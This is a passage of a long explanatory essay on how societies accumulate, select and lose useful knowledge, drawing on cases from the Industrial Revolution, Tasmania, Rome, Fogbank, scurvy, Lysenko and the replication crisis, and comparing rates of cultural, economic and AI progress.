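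According to Mokyr, the two kinds of knowledge developed largely apart until the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment brought them together. Engineers then used new findings about air pressure and vacuums to improve steam engines, and the way the engines behaved raised new questions for scientists. In 1828 the Scottish inventor James Neilson found that blowing hot air into iron furnaces saved fuel. He had learnt from a calculation by the French chemist Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac how much gases expand when heated. In terms of the growth formula, Mokyr's argument is that explanations keep the gain per cycle from shrinking once people have tried the obvious variations.

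He adds two conditions. Britain had many skilled craftsmen and engineers who could turn a design into a working product, and it was relatively open to change. People whose living depends on old machines often try to stop new ones. Parliament gave such groups a place to negotiate compromises but made it harder for them to block change altogether. The Nobel Prize paper suggests that AI could strengthen the exchange between explanations and recipes and so speed up the accumulation of useful knowledge.

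Mokyr accepts that many early machines of the Industrial Revolution owed little to science, which is a difficulty for his theory. In an index of scientific papers from 1665 to 1800, only 4% were on mechanics and 6% on chemistry, compared with 19% on astronomy and 18% on zoology. Mokyr answers that his theory is mainly about what happened next. He thinks that without a growing body of explanations, the first wave of inventions would have reached diminishing returns and stopped, as earlier waves had. He also counts careful description as useful knowledge. People in the eighteenth century measured and tabulated heat, electrical properties and the strength of materials before they understood them.

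Robert Allen, another economic historian, looks instead at prices. British wages were high and coal was cheap, so a machine that used coal to save labour was more likely to pay for itself in Britain than elsewhere. The first steam engines wasted so much fuel that they made most sense at coal mines, where it cost almost nothing. British engineers gained experience with them there and gradually improved them, until they used little enough coal to be worth buying in countries where fuel was expensive. On this account, people in other countries may have been just as capable of inventing such machines but had less reason to try.

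The economist Douglass North emphasised property rights. With Barry Weingast, he argued that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 gave Parliament enough power over the Crown to make the government's promises credible. Lenders could expect repayment, and people who invested in a business had less reason to fear that the king would seize the proceeds. An inventor who needs ten years to recover the cost of a machine benefits from this security.

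Mokyr objects that economic explanations of this sort focus on why Britain went first, although several Western countries soon followed, and do not explain why technology kept improving. Venice and the Dutch Republic had grown rich through trade, credit and enforceable contracts, yet both had lost their lead by 1800. That is reasonable evidence that good commercial institutions are not enough, though they may still be necessary. Allen's account explains the first machines and where people used them better than it explains why invention continued for two centuries under very different wages and fuel prices.

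The historical evidence cannot settle how much each cause contributed. The Industrial Revolution happened once, and the proposed causes were present in the same few countries at about the same time. Growth followed the Enlightenment in both time and place, but as Mokyr admits in his *Weber Lecture*, this correlation is not proof. The causes may also have produced one another. High wages can result from earlier improvements in technology as well as encourage new ones. And in Mokyr, in *The Market for Ideas and the Origins of Economic Growth*|

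, the Enlightenment is also the source of institutional reforms that protected growth from predatory rulers, so his explanation and North's partly overlap.

Mokyr traces the Enlightenment partly to Europe's political fragmentation, which made it hard for any one authority to suppress new ideas. A thinker in trouble with one ruler could often move to another's territory, and letters and books kept scholars in contact across borders. The partly connected groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment similarly kept different approaches alive long enough to combine them.

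### How prices combine scattered knowledge

Scientific publication works well for general facts, but much useful knowledge is local and soon out of date. *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), gives the example of a shipper who earns a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper's knowledge of this week's empty space would be worthless in a journal next year. Nobody could collect all such knowledge in one place, and statistics leave out the details that matter for a particular decision.

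Hayek argued that prices let people act on what others know without learning it themselves. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. Buyers compete for the remaining tin, and its price rises. A manufacturer on another continent sees the higher price and uses less tin, perhaps by switching to another metal. That raises the other metal's price, and its users adjust in turn. Only a few people need to know what happened, and the manufacturer does not need to know whether supply fell or demand rose.

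Prices are an unusual form of collective learning because they let people coordinate without copying one another's knowledge. This can be very fast, since a price can change within minutes of the news. But a price contains little that anyone can build on. A higher price for tin gives people a reason to look for a substitute but no information about which alloy will work. Hayek accepted that adjustments are never perfect and that the system works less well when prices are rigid.

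Hayek wrote the essay in response to Oskar Lange, an economist who defended a form of market socialism. W. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell later directly critiqued Hayek's case against central planning. Hayek's point about local knowledge does not depend on who is right, because a planner would also need to find out about the half-empty ships.

### Competition and learning by making

Markets also select among firms. In the United States, more than 10% of companies close every year and about as many open, according to the Nobel Prize paper. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 prize with Mokyr, built a mathematical model of this turnover in 1992. In their model, a firm invests in research to develop a better product, patents it and earns high profits until a competitor develops a better one. The prospect of a long lead encourages firms to spend more on research.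 But when all firms spend more, the next improvement comes sooner and each lead is shorter. The balance between these two effects determines how much firms spend and how fast the economy grows.

When a firm fails, much of its knowledge can survive, because competitors have studied its products and hired its staff. A market can therefore retain knowledge well even though many of its firms do not last.

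Firms also learn simply by making things. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright showed that the cost of an aircraft design fell in a regular way as a manufacturer built more of them. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he looked only at improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, not at gains from new designs. Later researchers applied the same relationship, now known as Wright's law, to whole technologies. If $x$ is the number of units ever made and $C_1$ is the cost of the first, the cost of the next is

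$$C(x) = C_1 x^{-b}$$

Every doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$. If costs fall by 20% per doubling, then $2^{-b} = 0.8$ and $b$ is about 0.32. After ten doublings, the cost is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of its original level.

How long this takes depends on how fast cumulative output grows. At a growth rate of $g$ per year, ten doublings take $10 \ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$ years, which is about 26 years at 30% growth and about 73 years at 10%. The gain per doubling is the same at both rates, but each doubling takes 2.6 years at 30% growth and 7.3 years at 10%.

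Growth in production matters because each doubling of cumulative output requires as many units as the firm has made so far. A factory that has made 1,000 units and makes 1,000 more each year completes its first doubling in one year and its second two years later. Ten doublings would take it 1,023 years in total.

In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested several such rules on data from 62 technologies. According to the summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Moore's law originally described the growing number of transistors on a computer chip. Applied to costs, it means they fall by a constant percentage each year, however much people produce. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law gave only slightly better forecasts, and that the two rules usually erred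 in the same direction.

The worked example helps to explain why Wright's law and Moore's law are so hard to tell apart. If cumulative output grows by a steady 30% a year, Wright's law implies that costs fall by about 8% a year, which is the same steady decline that Moore's law describes. The difference matters to a government that wants cheaper solar panels. Subsidies for buyers will speed up progress if production causes costs to fall, but they may do much less if costs fall for other reasons, such as research done elsewhere, and cheaper panels then attract more buyers.

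### What markets select badly

Markets favour improvements that somebody can sell at a profit, which are not always the most valuable. Later inventors build on a discovery without paying for most of its value, so the firm that made it earns less than society gains. The problem is especially serious in basic research, which may have no application for decades. Gay-Lussac's calculation helped Scottish ironmasters save fuel, for instance, but he had no obvious way to charge them for it. Universities, public funding and credit for priority give people other reasons to do such work.

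In Aghion and Howitt's model, firms can also spend too much on research. A product only slightly better than its rival may capture the whole market. The new firm then makes a large profit, but most of it comes at the old firm's expense and society gains little. Whether research needs a subsidy therefore depends on the industry. Their theory also implies that innovation slows when a market has too few or too many competitors.

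A new technology can harm people who neither buy nor sell it. If the price leaves out the damage from pollution, a dirty factory can undercut a clean one, so competition favors the wrong method. Mokyr argues that such harms sometimes prompt people to find solutions, but the Nobel Prize paper notes that this often requires well-designed policies. One of its examples is antibiotic resistance, which doctors recognized early. In 1951 Corner and Mason called resistant bacteria a potential menace to the rest of the community and condemned indiscriminate use of streptomycin. A manufacturer could profit from every dose it sold, even though resistance would harm future patients.

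## How societies lose knowledge and institutions

Knowledge can vanish from one place while people elsewhere still have it. People can also know how to do something but lack the materials, the customers or the freedom to do it. When a town's only glassworks closes, the town keeps the craft while its glassblowers are alive, but has probably lost it forty years later. Archaeologists often find only that an object stopped appearing, and have to work out whether people there forgot how to make it or knew how but were unable to.

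### Too few people to learn from

Tasmania is the best-known example of a society that seems to have lost technology through isolation, though archaeologists disagree about the evidence. People walked there from Australia more than 30,000 years ago, before rising seas turned it into an island. Henrich dates the separation to between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, while *The archaeology of eastern Lutruwita (Tasmania)* (Cosgrove, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives a date of about 14,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net.

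Tasmanians may never have had some of these tools, so a small tool kit does not prove a loss. Wood and fibre usually rot, so the best evidence of loss comes from bone tools. At Rocky Cape, on the north-west coast, there were three stone tools for every bone tool about 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Henrich suggests that people had used some of them to sew warm clothing, so when they stopped making bone tools, they may also have lost the skill of sewing such clothing.

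Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian archaeological sites about 3,800 years ago. By one estimate, fish had earlier supplied about a fifth of the meat people ate, yet Europeans found that Tasmanians refused to eat fish and were disgusted by the idea. One researcher thinks the older fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, but Henrich points out that the later layers still contain seal bones but no fish bones.

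In Henrich's account, Tasmania's isolation cut the number of people who could learn from one another below what the harder crafts required. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, Read (2006) replies that Tasmanians had tools good enough for the work they did. He thinks people more often drop a skill because they have changed how they get food, or because the skill takes too long to learn, than because they have no expert to copy.

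Henrich answers by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and where people ate much the same kinds of food. The Fuegians hunted with bows, barbed spears and seal-hide nets, and wore sewn capes and moccasins. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. This makes it hard to argue that such tools were useless on a cold coast. But the comparison covers only two places, which also differed in other ways.

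Vaesen and colleagues raise a more damaging objection. They argue that bone points are the only objects Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and necklaces of pierced shells, all of which were harder. In Henrich's model, the harder skills should have been lost first. The two sides also disagree about the boats, which Vaesen and colleagues describe as seaworthy bark canoes and Henrich describes as crude rafts that women often pulled along while swimming. When Henrich and colleagues replied to the wider critique, they left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on this case.

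The dates also fit more than one explanation. Bone tools lasted at least 6,000 years after the sea cut Tasmania off, and about 10,000 years if Cosgrove and colleagues are right. A group just below Henrich's threshold would lose a skill slowly, so the delay is compatible with his model. But changes in climate, prey or custom could also have had an effect in that time.

Some claims of Tasmanian decline rested on very little evidence. The archaeologist Rhys Jones, who excavated Rocky Cape, also asserted in 1977 that Tasmanians had forgotten how to make fire. In *The polemics of making fire in Tasmania*, Taylor traces this claim to a few ambiguous historical sources and attributes its popularity to Jones's persuasive writing and a successful film. Later research has found evidence of trade, complex ritual and careful burning of the land to encourage game, according to *A triumph of human resilience*,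 McShane's (2025) review of Shayne Breen's history of the island.

The losses that followed the British colonisation of Tasmania in 1803 are much better documented. Colonists killed or removed most of the Aboriginal population, and the original languages fell out of use. Over several decades, Aboriginal Tasmanians have built a composite language, palawa kani, from written records and remembered fragments, and it now has fluent speakers. One of their main sources is the journal of George Augustus Robinson, the official who arranged the removal of the surviving Tasmanians from the island.

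The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of north-west Greenland lost several technologies and later regained them. Their ancestors brought kayaks and large skin boats to the area in the thirteenth century. From the seventeenth century the Inughuit had little or no contact with other people, and when the explorer John Ross met them in 1818, they believed they were alone in the universe. *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018) reports that they had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears. Without boats, they had to catch enough seals, walruses and narwhals from the ice in spring to last the summer. Explorers counted 140 people in the 1850s and about 100 in the early 1860s. Diseases brought by foreigners probably caused part of the decline.

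In the early 1860s a small group of Inuit from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, reached the Inughuit. Their leader, Qillarsuaq, had fled north after two killings, according to *Living in an oasis*. About 16 people completed the journey. One of them, still alive in 1903, told the explorer Knud Rasmussen that the newcomers had taught the Inughuit to build kayaks, shoot with bows and spear salmon. The newcomers adopted the local sledge because it was better than theirs. Many of them went home after a few years, but the Inughuit kept the skills they had learned.

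Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The Cultural Niche* (2011), attribute the Inughuit's loss of kayaks to an epidemic in the 1820s that killed older people who knew how to make them. But the Inughuit already lacked kayaks when Ross visited, before the epidemic, and *Life around the North Water ecosystem* concludes that kayak hunting had ended well before the nineteenth century. It also points to a shortage of wood. If people gave up kayaks because they had nothing to build them from, they lost the knowledge only later, when nobody was left who had built one. By the 1860s foreign ships had brought wood, so the Inughuit could use what newcomers taught them. Teachers and materials were enough to revive kayak building, even though the population had been small throughout.

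### When trade breaks down

People in a large economy can buy things that nobody nearby knows how to make. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins argues that this made the western Roman Empire both prosperous and fragile. Even modest households in Roman Britain used good wheel-made pots from distant workshops. During the fifth century, everyday coins, new buildings in brick or mortared stone, and wheel-made pottery disappeared. Potters in Britain did not use the wheel again for almost 300 years. Ward-Perkins judges that the British economy became simpler than it had been before the Romans came.

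His explanation is that specialists depended on one another. A potter who sold to thousands of households needed safe roads, merchants and customers with money. The empire had sent coins to Britain to pay its troops and officials, and when it stopped, the market shrank. Workshops closed, and no apprentices learnt the trade. Villagers who had bought their pots for generations then had to make their own, with little skill.

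The loss was regional. Builders in Constantinople completed the enormous dome of Hagia Sophia in 537, when hardly anyone in Britain was building in stone. Some of the skills came back from abroad. The eighth-century monk Bede recorded that the founder of his monastery brought masons from Gaul in the 670s, and then glaziers, because nobody in Britain knew how to make window glass. As in Greenland, a few people who had the skill could restore it far more quickly than local people could reinvent it.

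Historians influenced by Peter Brown emphasise what continued after Roman rule, including Christianity, Latin and much of Roman law. These could continue even as pots got worse and houses got smaller, since a church can preserve books in a region that no longer makes roof tiles. Pottery is useful evidence because it breaks easily but hardly decays, so archaeologists can compare what rich and poor people used over several centuries.

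Roman smelters released lead into the air when they refined silver, and some of it fell with the snow in Greenland, leaving a yearly record of Roman industry in the ice. McConnell, Wilson and colleagues (2018) measured the lead in ice layers dated from 1100 BC to AD 800. Estimated emissions peaked in the first two centuries of the empire, fell sharply during the plague that began in AD 165, and then stayed low for more than 500 years.

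Lead levels in the ice plunged more than two centuries before Roman rule ended in Britain, so the collapse there cannot have caused the drop. Lead mainly tracks silver mining, much of it in Spain, and an economy can shift to other activities when its mines decline. The ice is good evidence of when a major industry shrank, but it reveals little about what people knew, because output can fall without anyone forgetting how to smelt.

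### Skills that nobody wrote down

A wealthy country with good archives can lose a skill within one working lifetime. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by American submarines. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989, and the government needed more when it began to refurbish the warheads around 2000. According to a 2009 Government Accountability Office report, the government's nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

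Engineers built a new plant and followed the process as well as they could reconstruct it, but the product was faulty. Los Alamos National Laboratory later reported that the final material depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients. Modern suppliers purified the ingredient more thoroughly, which removed the impurity. The original workers could not have written down its role because they did not know it mattered.

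The plant was making usable Fogbank by 2008, but the effort had cost $69 million and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year. Better records would have saved time, but they would not have revealed the impurity. The case illustrates Mokyr's distinction between a recipe and an explanation. The first team had a recipe that worked by luck, and the second had to find out why it worked before it could repeat it. This account comes from the agencies involved, and it is hard for outsiders to check because the material is secret.

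### A wrong theory replaces a working remedy

Scurvy killed sailors on long voyages because their food contained almost no vitamin C. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind put 12 sailors with the disease on the same basic diet and gave each pair one of six remedies: cider, diluted sulphuric acid, vinegar, seawater, a spiced paste, or oranges and lemons. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the two men who had eaten it was fit for duty and the other was recovering well.

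Lind thought scurvy had several causes, including damp air, and did not conclude that it came from a lack of something in fruit. He recommended boiling citrus juice down to a syrup that would keep at sea, but the heat destroyed much of the vitamin C. The Royal Navy did not begin issuing lemon juice generally until 1795, almost half a century after his trial. Scurvy then became rare in the fleet.

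In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the Caribbean. Lime juice had only about a quarter as much vitamin C as lemon juice, and storage and processing destroyed some of that. The change seemed harmless because many doctors believed that acid prevented scurvy, and lime juice is at least as acidic. Few people noticed the difference, because steamships had made voyages shorter and sailors reached fresh food before they fell ill.

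Scurvy broke out on the British Arctic expedition of 1875–76, although the ships carried lime juice. Some doctors then began to doubt that citrus worked at all, and by the end of the century a popular theory blamed poisons in badly preserved meat. Robert Falcon Scott's men developed scurvy in the Antarctic in 1902, a century after the Royal Navy had largely eliminated it.

Researchers corrected the mistake by testing foods on animals. In Norway in 1907, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich showed that guinea pigs can get scurvy, which made quick experiments possible. Near the end of the First World War, researchers in London used guinea pigs to compare lemon and lime juice and found the lime juice far weaker. Chemists identified vitamin C in 1932. Kenneth Carpenter's *The History of Scurvy and Vitamin C* (1986) covers the episode.

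The navy took about fifty years to undo its switch from lemons to limes. Lind's book and the records of the 1790s had survived, but the navy had no reason to treat the two fruits differently, and voyages had become too short to expose the error.

### Political suppression

Soviet genetics was among the best in the world in the 1920s. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, rejected genetics and claimed that plants could pass on changes they acquired from their surroundings. He promised to improve harvests quickly, which appealed to a government facing severe food shortages. In 1940 police arrested his most prominent opponent, the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who died in prison in 1943.

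At a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy in August 1948, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Stalin had edited the text himself. Universities stopped teaching genetics, laboratories closed, and many biologists lost their jobs. The ban on genetics weakened after Stalin's death in 1953, but Lysenko remained powerful until Nikita Khrushchev lost office in 1964. Soviet schools and universities then began to teach genetics again.

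Dismissed geneticists still knew their subject, and some kept working quietly in institutes run by physicists, whose role in the nuclear programme gave them some protection. Researchers abroad had meanwhile worked out the structure of DNA, and their textbooks were available when the ban ended. The Soviet Union could therefore recover the knowledge fairly quickly, but its biology lagged for much longer because nobody had trained students in genetics for 16 years.

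The ban shows how a government can stop researchers from selecting good ideas. A failed field trial would normally have counted against Lysenko's methods, but people who reported one risked their careers. The famine of 1932–33 should not be blamed on him, however, because it came before he controlled the field and resulted mainly from forced collectivisation and the seizure of grain.

### When institutions reward the wrong things

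Science can also get worse without censorship or fraud. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath (2016), models 100 laboratories that test ideas and publish what they find. Careful work produces fewer errors but takes longer. In each round, an old laboratory closes, and a laboratory that has published a lot founds a new one, which copies its methods with small changes.

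Let $W$ be a laboratory's power, meaning its chance of detecting an effect that exists, and let $e$ be the effort it puts into avoiding mistakes. The chance that it reports an effect that does not exist is

$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1+(1-W)e}$$

With a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, the false positive rate is 5%, the conventional limit in many sciences. If effort falls to 1, the rate rises to 67%. If one in ten of the ideas tested is true, about 36% of positive results are false at the higher level of effort and about 88% at the lower level.

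In the simulations, effort declined to almost nothing because careless laboratories published more and had more successors. No scientist in the model cheats or intends to cut corners. Smaldino and McElreath also let laboratories repeat one another's work and penalised those whose results failed to replicate, which slowed the decline but did not stop it. The model is deliberately extreme, since real scientists also care about the truth and some employers read candidates' papers instead of only counting them.

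The Open Science Collaboration (2015), a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 psychology studies from three leading journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, compared with 36% of the repeats. The effects in the repeats were on average about half as large.

Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) objected that some replications had changed the original procedure and that some true findings would fail to replicate by chance alone. These are fair reasons not to conclude that 64% of the findings were false. They explain less well why the effects shrank so consistently, as we would expect if journals had mostly published results that chance had inflated.

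Changing the rules for publication can help. Some journals now accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 44% of such papers in psychology confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose this format for riskier ideas. Still, psychologists identified the problem and began to correct it within about a decade, through the same journals that had caused it.

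### Does culture drift?

The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar argument about whole societies in essays such as *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024). He thinks humanity used to consist of many small cultures, each with its own norms about family, work and status. War, famine and disease destroyed some of them, and the survivors' norms spread. Over the last few centuries, these cultures have merged into a few very large ones that rarely die out. Their norms now change faster, while selection among cultures has weakened. Hanson concludes that shared norms are drifting at random, much as an animal population accumulates harmful mutations when natural selection stops removing them.

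He applies this to norms that a whole society has to share, since nobody can test an alternative on a small scale. He does not extend it to technology or business, where thousands of firms still compete and the bad ones fail. His main evidence is that people in more than half of the world's countries now have too few children to replace themselves. If this continues, he expects small, insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, eventually to replace the dominant culture.

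The selection between groups that Hanson says has weakened may always have been slow. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) estimated that roughly 2% to 31% of groups in New Guinea died out per generation before colonial governments intervened. They concluded that a useful practice would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through such extinctions. Competition between groups may therefore never have kept norms well adapted to rapid change. People also copy neighbours who seem to be doing well, which spreads practices much faster and still happens.

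Lower child mortality, reliable contraception, and women's access to more education and better-paid work could also explain falling birth rates. Hanson calls a norm adaptive if the people who hold it multiply, whether or not it makes their lives better. A society might knowingly accept a smaller population in exchange for more freedom. His argument is strongest as a warning that nobody is checking the long-term effects of norms shared by billions of people. The claim that these norms are getting worse needs evidence from more than one trend.

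### Democratic decline

Political institutions can weaken even while people still remember how they used to work. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg asks several thousand experts to rate elections, courts, the press and other parts of government in nearly every country. Its *Democracy Report 2025* concludes that the average person in 2024 lived under about the same level of democracy as in 1985, and that 45 countries were becoming more autocratic. Freedom House, an American organisation, recorded a nineteenth consecutive year of global decline in its own ratings.

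The size of the fall in democracy depends on how countries are weighted. V-Dem's comparison with 1985 weights them by population, so changes in India have a very large effect. If every country counts equally, democracy in 2024 was at about its 1996 level.

Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, question whether democracy has declined globally. Expert ratings involve judgement, and experts may have become stricter after reading constant news about threats to democracy. Little and Meng instead used indicators that need less interpretation, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits, and found little change over the previous decade.

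Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) defended the expert ratings. A leader who controls the television stations and the courts can hold elections on time, respect the count and still make defeat very unlikely, and simple indicators may not show this. Knutsen and colleagues also found little sign that experts had become more pessimistic in general. Both sides accept that democracy has deteriorated badly in particular countries, such as Hungary after 2010. The evidence for those cases is stronger than for a precise worldwide trend.

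Democracies often recover from decline, but the recovery may not last. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2025) found that about half of all periods of democratic decline since 1900 turned into periods of improvement. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) reply that most recent recoveries soon reversed. A new government can restore the old election law in a week, but judges appointed by its predecessor may serve for decades, and citizens who have stopped trusting the courts may take as long to trust them again.

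### How rare is worldwide loss?

Potters abroad still used the wheel after British potters had stopped, and geneticists abroad continued their work while the Soviet Union banned genetics. Cases like these support the view that knowledge seldom disappears from the whole world, because people keep it in many places. If each of ten communities has a 50% chance of losing a skill in a given century, and each loses skills independently, the chance that all ten lose it is only about 0.1%. Printing and digital copying have since multiplied the number of places where knowledge is kept.

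Some losses were nevertheless complete, or nearly so. In 1901, divers found the Antikythera mechanism in a Greek shipwreck. It is a bronze device from the second or first century BC, with at least 30 gears, that predicted eclipses and the positions of the Sun and Moon. Craftsmen in the Byzantine and Islamic worlds later made simpler geared calendars, but no comparable machine is known from before the astronomical clocks of fourteenth-century Europe. Historians know about this loss only because one device survived in a shipwreck. Knowledge that left no trace cannot appear in lists of known losses, so those lists make worldwide loss look rarer than it was.

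Much knowledge has also only ever existed in a few places. Cámara-Leret and Bascompte (2021) examined about 12,500 medicinal uses of plants recorded among indigenous peoples in North America, the north-western Amazon and New Guinea, and found that more than 75% were known to speakers of only one language. Many of these languages have few young speakers, and when one dies out, any unrecorded remedies may be lost with it. Some of those remedies probably don't work, but nobody can test them once they are lost.

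The calculation also assumes that communities fail independently, which is least true of closely connected ones. Doctors in several countries accepted the same mistaken theories of scurvy because they read one another's work. Psychologists around the world used similar methods and submitted to the same journals, so thousands of copies of an unreliable result gave no protection against its error. Extra copies protect knowledge from fire, war and the deaths of experts, but people can find a shared mistake only if someone tests the idea again or has kept an alternative to it.

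## Whether faster ways of learning have overtaken slower ones before

Human culture seems to have overtaken genetic evolution. In genetic evolution, a useful trait begins with a random mutation and passes only from parents to offspring, so each round of improvement takes at least a generation. In culture, a hunter can improve a spear on purpose, and neighbours of any age can copy it within the season. If culture did overtake genes, that is the closest precedent for AI-driven research overtaking culture.

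### Culture against genes

Culture sometimes changes slowly. Hunter-gatherers in northern Asia kept the same kind of small stone blades for at least 3,000 years, and Japanese smiths have made swords in essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. But biologists can watch the bodies of Darwin's finches change from year to year. To find out whether cultural or biological change is typically faster, *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compares 573 rates of change in human-made objects, mostly from North America, with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. The objects included stone points, clay pots, glass beads and houses.

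He expressed both in darwins, a unit that biologists use for the speed of evolution. If the average size of something goes from $v_1$ to $v_2$ over $\Delta t$ million years, its rate is

$$d = \frac{\ln v_2 - \ln v_1}{\Delta t}$$

An arrowhead that grows from 30 to 33 millimetres in a century changes at a rate of about 950 darwins. Darwins are based on the logarithm of size, so a 10% change counts the same in a bead as in a house. Perreault ignored the direction of change, so his figures measure how fast things changed, not whether they improved.

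The average rate was 4,709 darwins for objects and 3,187 for animals, but these averages can't be compared fairly because rates look higher over shorter intervals, and the intervals in the two samples differed. Perreault therefore fitted a line to each set of rates and compared the lines at equal intervals.

| Interval | Animals (darwins) | Technologies (darwins) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,104 | 76,104 | 1.0 |
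| One year | 14,707 | 21,989 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 61 | 349 | 5.7 |

Over a thousand years, a typical animal trait changes by about 6% and a typical technology by about 42%, but over a month there is no difference between the two. Culture gained its lead because its changes kept adding up for longer. Part of the pattern, however, may arise because animals' bodies can respond directly to their surroundings without genetic change, which would raise the biological rates over short intervals.

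Many of the fastest-changing animals have short lives. To allow for this, Perreault recalculated the rates as change per generation, counting a human generation as 20 years, and left out fossils because their generation times are too uncertain. By this measure, culture changed faster than biological evolution over every interval. He concludes that culture lets a long-lived species adapt as fast as only short-lived ones otherwise could, without giving up a large brain and a long childhood.

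Perreault's study probably underestimates rapid cultural change. When objects at a site change suddenly, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the residents changed their habits or new people moved in, so he used only cases where the same people seemed to have stayed. He also measured only simple dimensions such as length and thickness, and he doubts how far the results apply to norms, institutions or the performance of computers.

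### Setting months against centuries

Perreault's warning about intervals matters for any comparison between AI and culture, because people usually measure AI progress over months and cultural change over centuries. By his figures, the typical rate of change for technologies is 63 times higher when measured over one year than over 1,000 years. If two identical processes followed his line for technologies, and someone measured one over three months and the other over three centuries, the first would appear about 70 times faster.

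The effect has two main causes. Over a long interval, increases and decreases partly cancel out. Many traits also stop changing once they work well enough, so their average rate of change falls as the interval gets longer.

*An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity* (Azumagakito, Suzuki and Arita, 2018) explains that steady change in one direction avoids the problem. A tool that gets 2% longer every year has a rate of about 19,800 darwins, whether measured over one year or a hundred. If it gets 2% longer one year and returns to its old length the next, the rate is still about 19,800 darwins over one year but zero over two.

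In the NanoGPT speedrun, progress could go in only one direction because each record had to beat the last, so reversals cannot have inflated the measured rate. The 31-fold speed-up in 22 months equals about 1.9 million darwins, three times the fastest rate in Perreault's sample, although making a program faster is not comparable to making an arrowhead wider. Progress in one direction can also level off, as it did for METR's agents after a few hours of good progress, and a rate measured over a short interval then overstates the long-run rate. A fair comparison would use equal intervals, or at least check that the AI rate stays as high over longer ones.

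A slower process may also keep up with a faster one. Azumagakito and colleagues simulated a population in which languages and the inherited ability to use them evolved together. Languages usually changed faster, but they fluctuated so much that genes could keep pace over long periods. Languages also died out if they moved beyond what anyone could learn. The simulation is far simpler than any real language, but AI research that depends on people to understand and use its findings could face a similar limit.

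### Two accelerations in the world economy

The economist Robin Hanson looked for similar changes of pace in the growth of the world economy. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) uses 54 estimates of world output over two million years. He found that a few long periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls modes, fit the estimates well, and his preferred model has three modes.

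| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up on previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | not applicable |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about AD 2020 | about 140 times |

The world economy doubled about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In his model, this is because industry was still gradually replacing the older economy. Farming had replaced foraging more abruptly, he suggests, because farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools.

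Each new growth mode started small inside the old one. Hanson points out that the number of scientific journals doubled every 15 years from about 1750, while world output took around a century to double. Eventually the whole economy grew at roughly the pace of the journals. But he adds that fast-growing activities almost always slow down once the size of the wider economy limits them. AI research could therefore look like the start of another mode without becoming one.

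Hanson calculates that the economy would double about every two weeks if the next speed-up were as large as the last two. That result depends heavily on his starting doubling time of 6.3 years. With a starting time of 15 years and the speed-ups of 60 and 250 times that he gives elsewhere, the new doubling time would be between three weeks and three months.

Two transitions are very little evidence for a pattern. Hanson adds a third by counting the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, though brain growth is not obviously comparable to economic growth. His forecast of when the next mode will arrive is even weaker. If industry had lasted through as many doublings as farming or foraging, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996, before he finished the paper. Other assumptions gave dates from 2067 to 2120. Using only data up to 1900, his preferred model predicted that output would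 grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but it actually grew 37-fold.

The early data are also poor, as Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model*. Most of the figures come from population estimates, assuming that people lived near subsistence, and only two figures cover the foraging era before 10,000 BC. Hanson wrote in the abstract of the December 2000 version that the record only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. *A note on historical economic growth* calls his forecast reasonable as a best guess, but says there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern.

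The same history can also look like one continuous acceleration. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models a world in which more people and output lead to more ideas, which lead to more output. Without random shocks, the growth rate depends on output $y$:

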